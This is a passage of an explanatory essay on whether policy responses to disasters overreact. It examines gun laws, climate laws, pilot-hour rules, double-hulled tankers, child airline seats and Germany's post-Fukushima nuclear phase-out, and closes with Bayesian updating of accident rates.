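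The study compares states with each other, so it would miss a response that happened in every state at once, as may have followed the murder of 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012. Shootings that killed ten or more people did seem to lead to more tightening laws under both parties, although that result rests on only 11 cases. Gun politics have also changed since 2014. *Gun control fails quickly in Congress after each mass shooting* (Poliquin, 2021) describes a gun-control movement with more money and better organisation. In 2020, states passed 42 laws that tightened restrictions and 14 that loosened them.

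Shootings might also affect gun laws by changing legislators' minds. To test this, Chen and Kappelman (2026), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, used voting records and a gun-control organisation's ratings of about 15,000 state bills to score 14,585 legislators' support for gun restrictions from year to year. For 90 legislators who had a mass shooting in their own district, scores hardly changed on average. The data rule out an average shift of more than about a fifth of the usual spread between legislators, and neither school shootings nor the deadliest attacks produced a detectable change.

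John McKinney, the Republican state senator for the Sandy Hook area, is a doubtful exception. He helped pass a strict gun law, and his score moved sharply towards restriction, but legislators with no shooting in their district made moves of that size about as often. Most of the change also appears in his score for 2012, and the shooting did not happen until the middle of that December.

Chen and Kappelman interviewed five California legislators to find out what held them back. One Republican said party leaders had warned that every tweet about gun control would add $1 million to the cost of defending the seat. The researchers could not confirm this. Chen and Kappelman's scores compare legislators with their colleagues and tie each year's results to a fixed scale of ideology, so they would probably miss a shift that a whole legislature made together.

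Together, the two studies indicate that legislators introduce more bills after a shooting but vote much as they did before, so what passes depends on who already had a majority. The opportunity may also be brief, since *How do mass shootings shape the social media discourse on guns* found that members of Congress may return to other subjects within two days.

### Climate laws after the storms of 1990

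Gun policy is unusually partisan, so it may be a poor guide to other fields. *The Impact of Climate Disasters on Climate Action* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2025) examines climate policy in Western Europe. It looks for years in which a country's number of weather disasters was at least four standard deviations above its own average. Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands qualified, all in 1990, when a series of windstorms crossed the continent within 35 days.

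They then counted laws to reduce greenhouse gas emissions (mitigation laws) in those four countries and 12 others. Neither group had passed such laws in the 1980s. The 12 began passing them in 1990, while the four passed none until 1997. Over the decade, the four had on average 0.303 fewer laws per country than the others, or about one fewer law across the four together. The average across all the countries was only 0.295 laws.

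A difference of one law is weak evidence, and the robustness tests weaken it further. When the researchers lowered the cutoff to three standard deviations, the effect disappeared. When they changed the date of the storms to 1991 or 1992, they got nearly the same result as for 1990, so the timing is little evidence that the storms caused the delay. The cutoff also selects years that were unusual for a country, which may not have been the most destructive. Britain is in the comparison group, although the storm Daria killed more than 40 people there. The study gives some reason to doubt that disasters speed up mitigation laws, but very little reason to think that they slow them down.

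*Defocusing disasters?*, a later paper by the same three economists (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026), proposes an explanation for such a slowdown. In their model, a disaster affects a government that wants to be re-elected in two ways. It makes voters keener on mitigation by raising their estimate of future climate risk more than the evidence warrants. It also destroys output. A country with capital K that would have produced A × K produces only (A − δ) × K, where δ is the disaster's severity, and this smaller total has to cover rebuilding as well as mitigation and everyday consumption.

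When the disaster's severity, δ, is small, the extra concern can outweigh the extra cost, and mitigation rises. When δ is large enough, mitigation falls even though voters are more worried than before. This is most likely where politicians care little about the future or where mitigation does little to lower the risk. The usual theory of focusing events would predict that worse disasters bring stronger action, but the model predicts the opposite for the worst ones. This result comes partly from the basic version's assumption that a disaster raises the perceived chance of another by the same amount however severe it was, although the expected damage does grow with severity.

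The 1990 storms fit the pattern loosely. The countries with the greatest damage relative to their economies had the largest rise in public concern about global warming but the smallest rise in the number of mitigation laws. Luxembourg, which lost about 3% of its GDP, was the only country whose rate of passing such laws did not increase. The economists call this an illustration, not a causal test. It is also unclear why storm damage in 1990 would leave a country unable to afford a law in 1996.

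A government might instead respond by protecting itself against the next storm. The 2025 paper cites research on 15 extreme weather events in the United States, after which local governments adopted only adaptation measures, such as flood defences. These governments would appear inactive in a count of mitigation laws. But a small country's own emissions hardly affect its weather, so a sea wall may be a better response to the hazard than an emissions law.

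### Pilot hours after the Colgan crash

Judging whether a rule suits the danger requires examining particular rules, because counting laws can't show it. For example, the 2009 Colgan crash was followed by a requirement for 1,500 flying hours, though both pilots already had far more than that. But according to a pilot's blog, *Flight 3407 Crash Info*, the captain had 625 hours when Colgan hired him in 2005, so the rule would have kept him out of that job at the time.

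This is unlikely to have saved the flight. The captain would probably have built up the missing hours elsewhere, perhaps by teaching in small aircraft, and then applied again with the same record of failed tests. By 2009 he had more than twice the required total, yet he responded to the stall warning by pulling back on the controls when he should have pushed forward. Total hours are also a poor measure of experience with a particular aircraft. The captain had only 110 hours on the type that crashed, while the first officer had 774, according to Defense Daily's *Crew errors led to fatal Colgan Air crash*.

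The NTSB listed other contributing causes that an hours requirement does not address. The pilots had broken the rule against casual conversation at critical stages of a flight, and Colgan had inadequate procedures for choosing airspeeds in icy conditions. The board also criticised the first officer for not challenging the captain's departures from procedure. According to Plane & Pilot's *Analyzing Pilot Performance*, the board thought that training had not adequately prepared either pilot for an unexpected stall. The Christian Science Monitor's *Probe blames pilot errors for Colgan Air's Buffalo crash* reported that Colgan had no formal programme for weak pilots.

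Supporters of the rule point out that no US airline had another crash on that scale until the collision over the Potomac in 2025. But the rule took effect only in the summer of 2013, more than four years into that period. New limits on pilots' duty hours followed in 2014, and airlines had until 2019 to introduce better stall training. Fatal crashes were already so rare that no one can tell from the record which of these changes helped, or whether any did.

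Training records are more plentiful than crashes, so they allow a better test. The *Pilot Source Study* (2015), by researchers at several US aviation universities, compared new pilots at regional airlines before and after the rule. Those hired afterwards were more likely to need extra training or to drop out. Airlines were also hiring faster by then and may have been less selective, so the rule may not have caused the difference. Still, if 1,500 hours made pilots much better prepared, those hired after the rule should have done better in training.

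### Double hulls after the Exxon Valdez

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The NTSB blamed a tired and overworked third mate, a captain impaired by alcohol, the shipping company and the Coast Guard's poor monitoring of traffic. The best-known measure in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 addressed none of these failures. It required new tankers in US waters to have double hulls, with a gap between the outer plating and the oil tanks, and set a timetable for retiring most single-hulled ships by 2010 and the rest by 2015.

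When a ship hits a reef, a double hull can keep some or all of the oil in, whatever caused the accident, but it can't prevent the accident itself. A Coast Guard study estimated that a double hull would have reduced the Exxon Valdez spill by more than half. The double-hull rule was therefore reasonably well targeted, even though it ignored the human errors behind the accident. The hours rule acts much earlier in the chain of events and helps only if inexperience is the problem.

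Later accidents support this. Yip, Talley and Jin (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Double Hulls in Reducing Vessel-Accident Oil Spillage*, analysed US accidents from 2001 to 2008 and estimated that double hulls reduced the average size of a spill by 62% for tankers and 20% for barges. The worldwide record is harder to interpret. These are the approximate figures for spills of more than 700 tonnes from the tanker owners' pollution federation, ITOPF:

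| Decade | Large tanker spills per year |
|---|---|
| 1970s | 25 |
| 1980s | 9 |
| 1990s | 8 |
| 2000s | 3 |
| 2010s | 2 |

The biggest fall in oil spills came before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, so much of the difference between the 1970s and the 2010s cannot be credited to double hulls. The next large fall came in the 2000s, when the double-hull rule should have had an effect because double-hulled ships were replacing the old fleet. Satellite navigation, stricter inspections and heavier liability for spills probably contributed too.

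None of this shows that the rule was worth its cost. Brown and Savage (1996), in *The Economics of Double-Hulled Tankers*, estimated that the benefits would fall well short of the cost of building and running the ships. Their estimate depends heavily on the value placed on a clean coastline and on how often single-hulled tankers would have had another very large spill. Double hulls may therefore have addressed the right problem but cost too much.

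### Child seats on aircraft

Four months after the Exxon Valdez spill, a United Airlines jet crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing 112 people. Four small children were travelling on adults' laps. Before the landing, the crew told the adults to hold the children on the floor, and one of the four died. The NTSB then asked the FAA to require a proper restraint for every child.

The FAA has never required children under two to have their own seats on planes. It explained in 2005 that families who had to buy an extra ticket might drive instead, and that driving is much more dangerous than flying. A rule that made flying safer for small children could therefore lead to more deaths overall.

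In *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children Traveling on Commercial Airplanes*, Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003) estimated that requiring child seats would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in US air crashes. Extra road deaths would cancel that benefit if more than about 5–10% of the affected families switched to driving. Even if no family switched, each dollar the rule added to the cost of a family's round trip would add about $6.4 million to the cost of preventing one death, so an extra $200 per trip would mean nearly $1.3 billion per death prevented.

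The NTSB disputed the FAA's argument, doubting that so many families would drive. People do sometimes switch from flying to driving in large numbers. Gerd Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the 11 September 2001 attacks because they avoided flying. But those people switched out of fear, and ticket prices may have a weaker effect. The FAA's argument also depends on what airlines charge, because cheap or free seats for infants would give families little reason to drive. The objection on cost is harder to answer, since somebody has to pay for the seat.

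The FAA resisted a vivid case here because it counted deaths outside aviation as well as within it. It would be worth doing the same for the pilot-hours rule, because if a shortage of qualified pilots leads airlines to drop flights from small cities, some of those passengers will drive too.

### Reforms that were already waiting

Disasters may be politically useful even if they are poor evidence. Luca and colleagues suggest this about their own results: when an issue is usually deadlocked, a shocking event may create an opening for changes that people had wanted all along, so a burst of legislation need not be an overreaction. Political scientists call such an opening a policy window. On this view, the disaster only helps pass a reform that the data justify.

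Double hulls fit this account. In 1975 James Card, a Coast Guard officer, studied groundings in US waters and found that a double bottom would have prevented most of the oil spills. The US government pressed for an international requirement in the 1970s, but other countries rejected it. When the Exxon Valdez spill made the idea popular in 1989, Congress already had a 14-year-old engineering case for it. The move of helicopter Route 4 away from Washington's airport is similar, since controllers had proposed it after a near miss in 2013.

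A disaster can also help pass a reform whose main benefit has little to do with that disaster. In 2014 California allowed courts to take guns temporarily from people who seem dangerous, after a man killed six people in Isla Vista. *The origins of California's gun violence restraining order law* notes that 65% of US gun deaths in the previous year were suicides. Such laws may help most by preventing suicides. Swanson and colleagues (2017) estimated that an older Connecticut law prevented one suicide for every 10 to 20 times police removed someone's guns.

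The pilot-hours rule is harder to defend in this way. The law that contained it also told the FAA to write new rules on pilot fatigue, which the NTSB had been requesting for about two decades. The FAA had proposed such rules in 1995 but had not finished them. The same crash therefore led to one reform with a long record of evidence behind it and another that had little to do with its causes. Asking how strong the case for each proposal was the day before the disaster helps to tell them apart.

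Relying on disasters to prompt new rules has other drawbacks. Single-hull tankers kept running aground during the 15 years between Card's study and the law. Even a very large disaster may not lead to a major safety law. The Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 released more than ten times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez, but Congress passed no comparable law, although the government broke up the agency responsible for offshore drilling and tightened its rules. The opportunity for change can also pass before the work is finished. AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reported that 21 months after the Washington collision, a committee was still pointing to an unresolved conflict over altitude requirements on the helicopter routes.

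Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Shock*, compared what governments did after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, and found no standard response. Some crises led to major new laws, some to reorganised agencies, and others to little change. The editors therefore focused particularly on how governments learn from a crisis. One chapter compares special commissions, appointed after a single disaster, with permanent safety boards such as the NTSB. A commission can look widely at politics and regulation, but it starts from nothing and disbands after it reports. A permanent board investigates many smaller accidents between the large ones, so it often has recommendations ready when politicians want to legislate.

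Politicians do not always choose the recommendations that are ready for them. After the Colgan crash the NTSB issued about two dozen, and Flying magazine argued at the time that the quality of training mattered far more than a minimum number of hours. Congress still wrote a 1,500-hour minimum into law. Such a minimum is easier to explain to voters and easier to check than better monitoring of weak pilots.

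## Was Germany's nuclear phase-out an overreaction to Fukushima?

Rules made after a disaster usually restrict an activity rather than end it, but Germany responded to the Fukushima accident by phasing out nuclear power. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Germany then had 17 reactors, which supplied roughly a quarter of its electricity. It took the oldest ones off the grid within days and closed the last three in April 2023. Critics argue that coal plants replaced much of the lost power, and that Germany therefore accepted more air pollution, an ordinary danger, to avoid the vivid but unlikely danger of a nuclear accident.

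### From the first phase-out law to the last closure

Germany decided to give up nuclear power long before Fukushima. In 2001 a government of Social Democrats and Greens reached an agreement with the energy companies, and parliament made it law in April 2002. The law banned new reactors. It also let each existing reactor produce a fixed further amount of electricity, equivalent to an operating lifetime of about 32 years, according to *Operating times and electricity volumes of German nuclear power plants* by BASE, the federal nuclear waste office.

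In December 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended these lifetimes by 8 years for reactors started up by 1980 and by 14 years for younger ones. It called nuclear power a bridge to renewable energy. The tsunami struck three months later. On 14 March 2011 the government announced a three-month "moratorium" to re-examine safety, and the seven oldest reactors shut down. An eighth, Krümmel, was already off the grid, according to BASE's *The nuclear phase-out in Germany*.

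In mid-May Germany's Reactor Safety Commission reported that the country's plants could withstand many severe external events, although the ones that had just shut down had weaknesses and would not survive a plane crash. Two weeks later *Germany's energy transition* (2011), the report of a second panel called the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply, recommended phasing out nuclear power within ten years. Parliament agreed on 30 June, by 513 votes to 79. The new law cancelled the 2010 extension, permanently closed the eight idle reactors and set a closing date for each of the other nine, the last at the end of 2022.

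The energy companies sued. Germany's highest court upheld most of the law but found that it partly violated their right to property, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016). The government later agreed to pay the companies about €2.4 billion. The court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* also held that the constitution allowed lawmakers to speed up the phase-out because of Fukushima, even without new findings about the danger of German reactors, but it did not decide whether doing so was wise.

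Six of the nine remaining reactors closed between 2015 and 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and gas became scarce, parliament let the last three run until 15 April 2023, but without new fuel.

In January 2026 Friedrich Merz, the chancellor and a member of Merkel's party, called the exit a serious strategic mistake. He complained that no other country makes things so difficult and expensive for itself, according to *Germany's nuclear energy regrets*, an article by the conservative US think tank American Experiment. But the reactors' owners are dismantling them and have shown little interest in restarting them. Merz also governs with the Social Democrats, who helped write the first phase-out law.

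### How much of this did Fukushima cause?

The answer depends on whether the phase-out is compared with the 2010 law or the 2002 law. Compared with the 2010 law, the response to Fukushima took 8 years of operation from each of seven reactors and 14 years from each of ten others, or 196 years in total. Compared with the 2002 law, it changed much less. A reactor that started up in 1980 would have reached 32 years in 2012, so the seven oldest were close to shutdown anyway. The 2002 law set its limit as an amount of electricity, so a reactor that had stood idle for long periods could have run somewhat later. Krümmel, which dates from the 1980s, lost several years even by this comparison.

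The 2010 law is the right comparison only if it would have lasted. BASE points out that the 2002 phase-out had no stable political consensus behind it, and neither did the 2010 extension. The Social Democrats opposed the extension, and they were back in government by the end of 2013. Without Fukushima, they would probably have tried to shorten reactor lifetimes again, though as Merkel's junior partner they might not have succeeded.

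The University of Texas at Austin's *Nuclear Power in Germany* (2014) questions whether fear alone explains Germany's decision. If it did, politicians should have been tempted to reverse the decision as the accident receded and worries about coal and electricity prices grew, but for a long time they weren't. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. By April 2023, after a winter of very high energy prices, 59% of Germans in a poll for the broadcaster ARD thought the final closures were wrong, but the government went ahead with them.

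Other countries reacted differently to the same accident. Nuclear Engineering International describes a 2020 paper in which Phil Johnstone and Andy Stirling compared Germany with Britain, which kept its plans for new reactors. They found that the state of Britain's nuclear industry and its need for power made it more likely than Germany to give up nuclear energy. Only differences in politics and consensus-building made a German exit more likely. Germany's anti-nuclear movement dated from the 1970s, and fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident had reached much of the country. Fukushima therefore probably explains the immediate shutdowns and the change of position by Merkel's party, but only part of the decision to end nuclear power.

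### What replaced the reactors

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha give the most detailed estimate of the cost in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, a 2022 journal article. Their 2019 working paper of the same name sets out the method.

The researchers had to estimate what each power plant would have done if Germany had kept its reactors. Simply comparing plants before and after March 2011 would be misleading because fuel prices and renewable capacity also changed. Coal became cheaper over the next few years while gas became more expensive, so coal plants would have run more in any case. Renewable capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2017, which tended to make coal plants run less.

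They began with hourly records of each large plant's electricity output from 2015 to 2017. They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each plant's output from demand, weather, fuel costs and the availability of other plants. They also treated each border crossing on the grid as a plant, with imports as positive output and exports as negative. They could then use the model to estimate output back to 2010, before plant-level records began.

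Next they modeled the grid as if the closed reactors had stayed open. They assumed that the reactors would have run at 80% of capacity on average, subtracted that electricity from the demand left after wind and solar power, and used the model to predict what the other plants would have produced to meet the rest. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of the closures.

| Source | Average change per year due to the closures |
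|---|---|
| Nuclear | −53.2 TWh |
| Hard coal | +28.5 TWh |
| Net imports | +10.2 TWh |
| Gas | +8.3 TWh |
| Other, mostly lignite (brown coal) | about +6 TWh |

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. Hard coal and lignite together replaced about two-thirds of the lost nuclear output. Germany was a net exporter of power throughout the period, so "net imports" here mostly means lower exports.

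Defenders of the phase-out can correctly point out that coal plants produced no more electricity in 2017 than in 2010. The estimate is consistent with this, because it implies that coal output would have fallen substantially if the new wind and solar power had replaced coal instead of nuclear.

On data not used to train it, the model predicted a plant's annual output well, explaining 93% of the variation, but it explained only 61% of the hourly variation. A larger uncertainty is whether Germany would have had the same power plants if the reactors had stayed open. The closures remained costly when the researchers reran the model with fewer fossil plants and then with less renewable energy.

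The closures also cut nuclear plants' profits by about $1.6 billion a year and raised those of coal and lignite plants by about $0.7 billion. The four companies that owned the reactors also owned many fossil plants, which may have softened their opposition to the phase-out.

### How pollution became deaths

The number of deaths is also an estimate, because nobody can identify the people killed by the extra coal smoke. Jarvis and colleagues calculated it in two ways. In their preferred method, they multiplied the extra fuel each plant burned by that plant's reported emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and particles. They then applied an earlier study's estimate of the harm to health from the nearest of about 400 large European coal plants. This gave more than 1,100 extra deaths a year.

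The second method starts from measured air. The researchers used pollution monitors near each plant to see how much dirtier the air became when it produced more electricity. They then converted the change into deaths:

extra deaths = population × death rate × (1 − e^(−ρΔ))

Δ is the rise in pollution, and ρ measures how strongly deaths respond to it. A study of more than 350,000 Europeans had found that death rates were 7% higher for every additional 5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, which makes ρ about 0.0135 per microgram. In a population of a million with 11,000 deaths in a normal year, one additional microgram would mean about 150 more deaths a year.

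This method puts the harm at the equivalent of roughly 540 deaths a year, about half the first method's estimate. It counts only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, about 7.5% of the population, but fine particles travel much further, so a lower figure is expected.

The working paper valued each death at $7.9 million, so deaths from pollution cost $8.7 billion a year. Climate damage added $1.8 billion and higher operating costs $1.6 billion. After small adjustments for illness, nuclear waste and accident risk, the total was about $12 billion a year, or €11 billion at the exchange rate of the time.

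The published paper lowered this to between €3 billion and €8 billion. In *Out of phase*, Deschenes (2022) mentions that the final version used data up to 2019 and allowed for faster investment in renewables, but does not break down the reduction. The working paper's tests suggest that the treatment of deaths matters more than renewables. Valuing a life at $3 million, as the OECD does for Germany, cut the total to $6.4 billion, while assuming more renewables cut it only to $10.4 billion. Using the lower death estimate from the air monitors would give about $8 billion. A range is better than a single figure here because the largest item is the number of deaths multiplied by the value of a life, and both numbers are contestable.

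The climate share may also be too high. European law caps the total carbon emissions of power plants, so extra emissions in Germany can force cuts elsewhere. The cap does not protect people who live downwind of a coal plant from its air pollution.

Later estimates of the deaths vary widely. A preprint by Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, attributed 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of emissions to the closures since 2011. Its figure of about 500 deaths a year is less than half the working paper's. But in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a report for the campaign group WePlanet, Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues estimated 19,200 deaths and 730 million tonnes. WePlanet (2026) has since raised these totals to 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes.

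The campaign reports assume that coal replaced 98% of the lost nuclear output up to 2023. Raising that share from the two-thirds in Jarvis and colleagues' model to 98% would increase the death toll by about half, too little to explain a threefold difference between two estimates that share some authors. The preprint and the working paper are more reliable, and they suggest between 500 and 1,100 deaths a year.

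### How likely would an accident have to be?

Whether the closures were worth this cost depends on how much accident risk they removed. If they cost C a year and an accident would cost L, they break even when they lower the yearly probability of an accident by C divided by L. The table uses the published range for C.

| Assumed cost of one accident | Probability needed at €3 billion a year | Probability needed at €8 billion a year |
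|---|---|---|
| €250 billion | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| €500 billion | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| €1 trillion | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| €5 trillion | 0.06% | 0.16% |

The Japan Center for Economic Research put the cost of Fukushima at $330 billion to $750 billion over forty years, so €500 billion is a reasonable starting point for the cost of a similar accident in Germany. To justify their cost at that figure, the closures had to remove an accident risk of 0.6% to 1.6% a year, equivalent to one such accident every 60 to 170 years.

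The working paper cites an estimate that the world's reactors have a 50% chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, or about 0.5% to 1.2% a year. To break even, the German closures would have had to remove about as much risk as this estimate gives for all the world's reactors combined. Germany had less than 4% of them. If its reactors were as dangerous as the average, their share of the risk would be about 0.02% to 0.05% a year, and breaking even would require a risk at least 13 times as large. Some German reactors were still open in 2019, when the published data end, which widens the gap.

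The working paper makes a similar calculation for the 21 years to 2032, using its higher estimate of the phase-out's cost and assuming that an accident would cost $750 billion. For the phase-out to break even, the chance of an accident in Germany over that period would have to be one in three. The accident frequency cited in the paper implies a chance of about 1% at most.

These frequencies are uncertain, and German reactors might differ from the average in either direction. Jarvis and colleagues think German reactors were almost certainly safer. Svenja Schulze, then environment minister, worried about ageing reactors across Europe and argued that operators cannot simply upgrade them, according to Clean Energy Wire (2021). The seven oldest German reactors may well have accounted for more than their share of the risk. But the gap would remain even if the accident rate were wrong by a factor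 of two or three.

Keeping the reactors would also have required investment, which one estimate put at €500 million per reactor, or €8.5 billion altogether. But closing them created a need for new fossil plants, which would have cost $8 billion to $28 billion, so investment costs don't justify the decision.

The calculation also assumes that the only alternative to closure was doing nothing. Germany could have improved flood defences and backup power, or closed only the reactors most vulnerable to a plane crash. If cheaper measures like these had removed half of the accident risk, full closure would have removed only the other half.

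Critics who blame Fukushima for the full €3 to €8 billion overlook the 2002 law, under which most of the older reactors would have stopped within a few years anyway. The estimate compares the closures with a Germany whose reactors kept running after 2011. A large part of the later cost is therefore due to the original phase-out, unless the 2010 extension would have survived.

### The case for closing the reactors

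The Ethics Commission had 17 members, including a cardinal, a trade union leader, an industrialist and the sociologist Ulrich Beck, and finished its work in eight weeks. It accepted that Fukushima had changed how people perceived the risks of nuclear energy, not the risks themselves. But it argued that the accident had exposed a weakness in the official assessments, which relied on assumptions such as a maximum height for a tsunami.

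Its members disagreed about how to judge such a danger. Some rejected nuclear power categorically. They held that the damage from the worst accident has no clear limit in space or time, that nobody has the right to impose it on others, and that multiplying it by a small probability understates the danger. They also argued that engineers can learn from road accidents how to make roads safer, but that nobody can accept reactor disasters as a way of learning. Other members wanted to compare nuclear power with the alternatives, since every source of energy carries some risk. Both sides agreed that people can be rational without ranking options by expected harm, and that it is reasonable to weigh a huge loss more heavily than many small ones with the same total.

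This objection is fair, but by the break-even calculation, the phase-out is justified only if a euro lost in a nuclear accident counts at least 13 times as much as a euro lost through pollution or higher costs. Someone could hold that view, but it goes well beyond ordinary caution.

People who hold the categorical position don't calculate the expected harm from nuclear power, because they set no limit on the damage an accident could do. But climate change may also do damage without clear limits, and replacing nuclear power with coal adds to it. A rule against risking unlimited harm therefore gives no basis for choosing between the two.

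The Commission partly anticipated this, warning that Germany could not simply replace its reactors with fossil fuels or nuclear power from neighbouring countries. Its members agreed that the reactors should run only until less risky sources could take over their capacity. They believed the first eight reactors already met this condition because Germany had 8.5 gigawatts of spare capacity. The later evidence is hard to reconcile with that belief, since much of the spare capacity burned coal. The Commission did think that even fossil fuels could be less risky than nuclear power if Germany kept to its climate targets, but it supported this mainly with studies of renewable energy and efficiency. The estimates of Jarvis and colleagues imply that the early closures did not meet the Commission's condition that the replacement sources be less risky.

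The benefit of avoiding nuclear waste was also limited. According to the German economy ministry (BMWK 2021), the faster phase-out avoided enough radioactive waste to fill some 500 CASTOR containers, the heavy casks that hold spent fuel. Germany still has to store about 1,900 of them, so it needs a repository either way. Estimates of the combined cost of waste and accident risk range from €1 to €4 per megawatt-hour of nuclear power. Even when Jarvis and colleagues assumed $30 per megawatt-hour, the benefit of the closures came to no more than $2 billion a year.

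BASE argues more convincingly that setting a closing date for the reactors made it possible to agree on where to put their waste. As long as opponents suspected a repository would help keep reactors open, they had a reason to block it. In 2013, a broad majority in parliament did pass a law on a new search for a site. The law aimed to choose one by 2031, but the federal company in charge has since said the search will take until at least 2046. Finland chose a site and built a repository while adding a reactor, so a phase-out is not necessary for such an agreement, though it may have been in Germany.

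Public consent may be the best reason for the decision. *Understanding the German Nuclear Exit*, published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the Greens, describes the phase-out as the result of fifty years of democratic debate. People can reasonably refuse a risk that experts consider small, particularly when they dread it and can't avoid it. The Ethics Commission observed that even citizens who had trusted the experts no longer wanted to leave such questions to them.

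But the public heard little about the risks of coal when it supported the phase-out. According to the Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020), the government made no cost-benefit assessment before it decided. Deschenes suggests that the policy may have stayed popular partly because people did not know what it cost. The people who breathed the coal smoke had no more chance to refuse it than a reactor's neighbours had to refuse the nuclear risk. A vote between keeping the reactors and several more years of heavy coal use would have been better evidence of consent, though it might still have gone the same way.

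Supporters also argue that the phase-out sped up the growth of renewable energy. After Fukushima, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewables from 30% to 35% of electricity. In the working paper, the estimated cost of the phase-out falls by $1.8 billion a year, or about 15%, if the phase-out is credited with all of that increase. The published paper also allowed for faster growth in renewables and still found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

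A study of Baden-Württemberg gives another reason for doubt. Two weeks after the accident, voters there elected Germany's first Green-led state government. *Green governments* (2020) compared the state with others and found that the new government had a negative effect on the share of wind energy. The result hardly changed when the comparison included only states that had also lost reactors in 2011. The study measures the effect of a Green government rather than the phase-out, but it shows that a strong public reaction against nuclear power did not automatically lead to the building of wind turbines.

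Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed the arguments on both sides. BASE points out that the war made nuclear plants targets for the first time, a danger that past accident rates don't reflect. The invasion also exposed the risk of relying on fossil fuels, since Germany was importing 55% of its natural gas and more than half of its hard coal from Russia. Neither consideration played much part in the 2011 decision.

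### Japan's shutdown

Japan had more reason than Germany to stop its reactors, because many of them were exposed to earthquakes and tsunamis like those that wrecked Fukushima. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and by May 2012 all of them were idle. A new regulator then wrote stricter standards, which each reactor had to meet before it could restart.

Japanese utilities replaced the nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi studied the effects in a 2019 working paper and in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021). They found, as Jarvis and colleagues also report, that people used less electricity when it cost more, and that more of them died in very cold weather, when heating protects health. In the working paper, they estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths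 between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28% of the population. They attributed slightly fewer deaths, roughly 1,230, to the evacuation around Fukushima.

These deaths are separate from any caused by air pollution, so the full toll of the Japanese shutdown was probably higher. In Germany the same effect would have been much smaller. The closures raised wholesale electricity prices by only about 4%, partly because Germany could trade power with its neighbours. Most German homes also burn gas or oil for heat, so electricity prices matter less for keeping them warm.

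Most of the people who died because of the Fukushima evacuation were elderly, and many of them had to leave hospitals and care homes in a hurry. Some experts think a smaller evacuation would have saved lives. Part of the harm people associate with a nuclear accident therefore comes from the response to it, and better emergency planning could reduce that part of the harm without closing any reactors.

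Japan has restarted more than a dozen reactors since 2015. Its rule allowed each plant to restart if it passed an inspection, whereas the German law set closing dates that no safety improvement could change.

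## How much should one disaster change an estimate of risk?

A disaster can change the best estimate of a risk as well as the public's perception of it. A reactor accident caused by a tsunami in Japan doesn't make a reactor in Bavaria more dangerous, but it may be evidence that engineers had underestimated the danger of reactors everywhere. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how much engineers already knew about the risk.

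### Updating a rate

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for combining old knowledge with new observations. It starts from a prior, which spreads belief over the possible accident rates before the new evidence arrives. If accidents occur independently and at a constant rate, a convenient prior is the Gamma distribution. Its shape depends on two numbers, a and b, and its mean is a/b. After n accidents in an exposure of T, the mean becomes

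(a + n) / (b + T)

The prior therefore works like an imaginary earlier record of *a* accidents in *b* units of exposure, and the real record adds to it.

Suppose two engineers both expect one accident per 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). The first has plenty of evidence, equivalent to 10 accidents in 100,000 reactor-years, while the second has very little, equivalent to a tenth of an accident in 1,000. Both then observe the same 1,000 reactor-years of operation. The table gives their estimates in accidents per 10,000 reactor-years.

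| Prior | Before | After one accident | After no accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 10, b = 100,000 | 1.0 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| a = 0.1, b = 1,000 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

One accident raises the first engineer's estimate by 9% and the second engineer's 5.5-fold, and both have reasoned correctly. The second engineer's prior gives slightly better than even odds that the rate is below one in a million, and a small chance that it is far above the average. An accident makes the very low rates implausible, so the estimate rises sharply.

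Readers can use the last column to check whether a strong reaction to an accident is consistent. Anyone whose estimate would rise 5.5-fold after an accident should also be willing to halve it after 1,000 reactor-years without one. A person who ignores accident-free years will end up overestimating the risk, and an operator who ignores accidents will underestimate it.

### What a clean record can show

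Before the first accident, the record can only set an upper limit on the risk. If each trial has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So n clean trials rule out, at 95% confidence, only risks higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well for more than about 30 trials. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when a report on an operation lists no complications.

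A self-driving car that has gone a million miles without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to three per million miles. If it fails on the next mile, the observed rate becomes about one per million, which the clean record had not ruled out, so the accident should surprise only people who had assumed there was no risk because there had been no harm.

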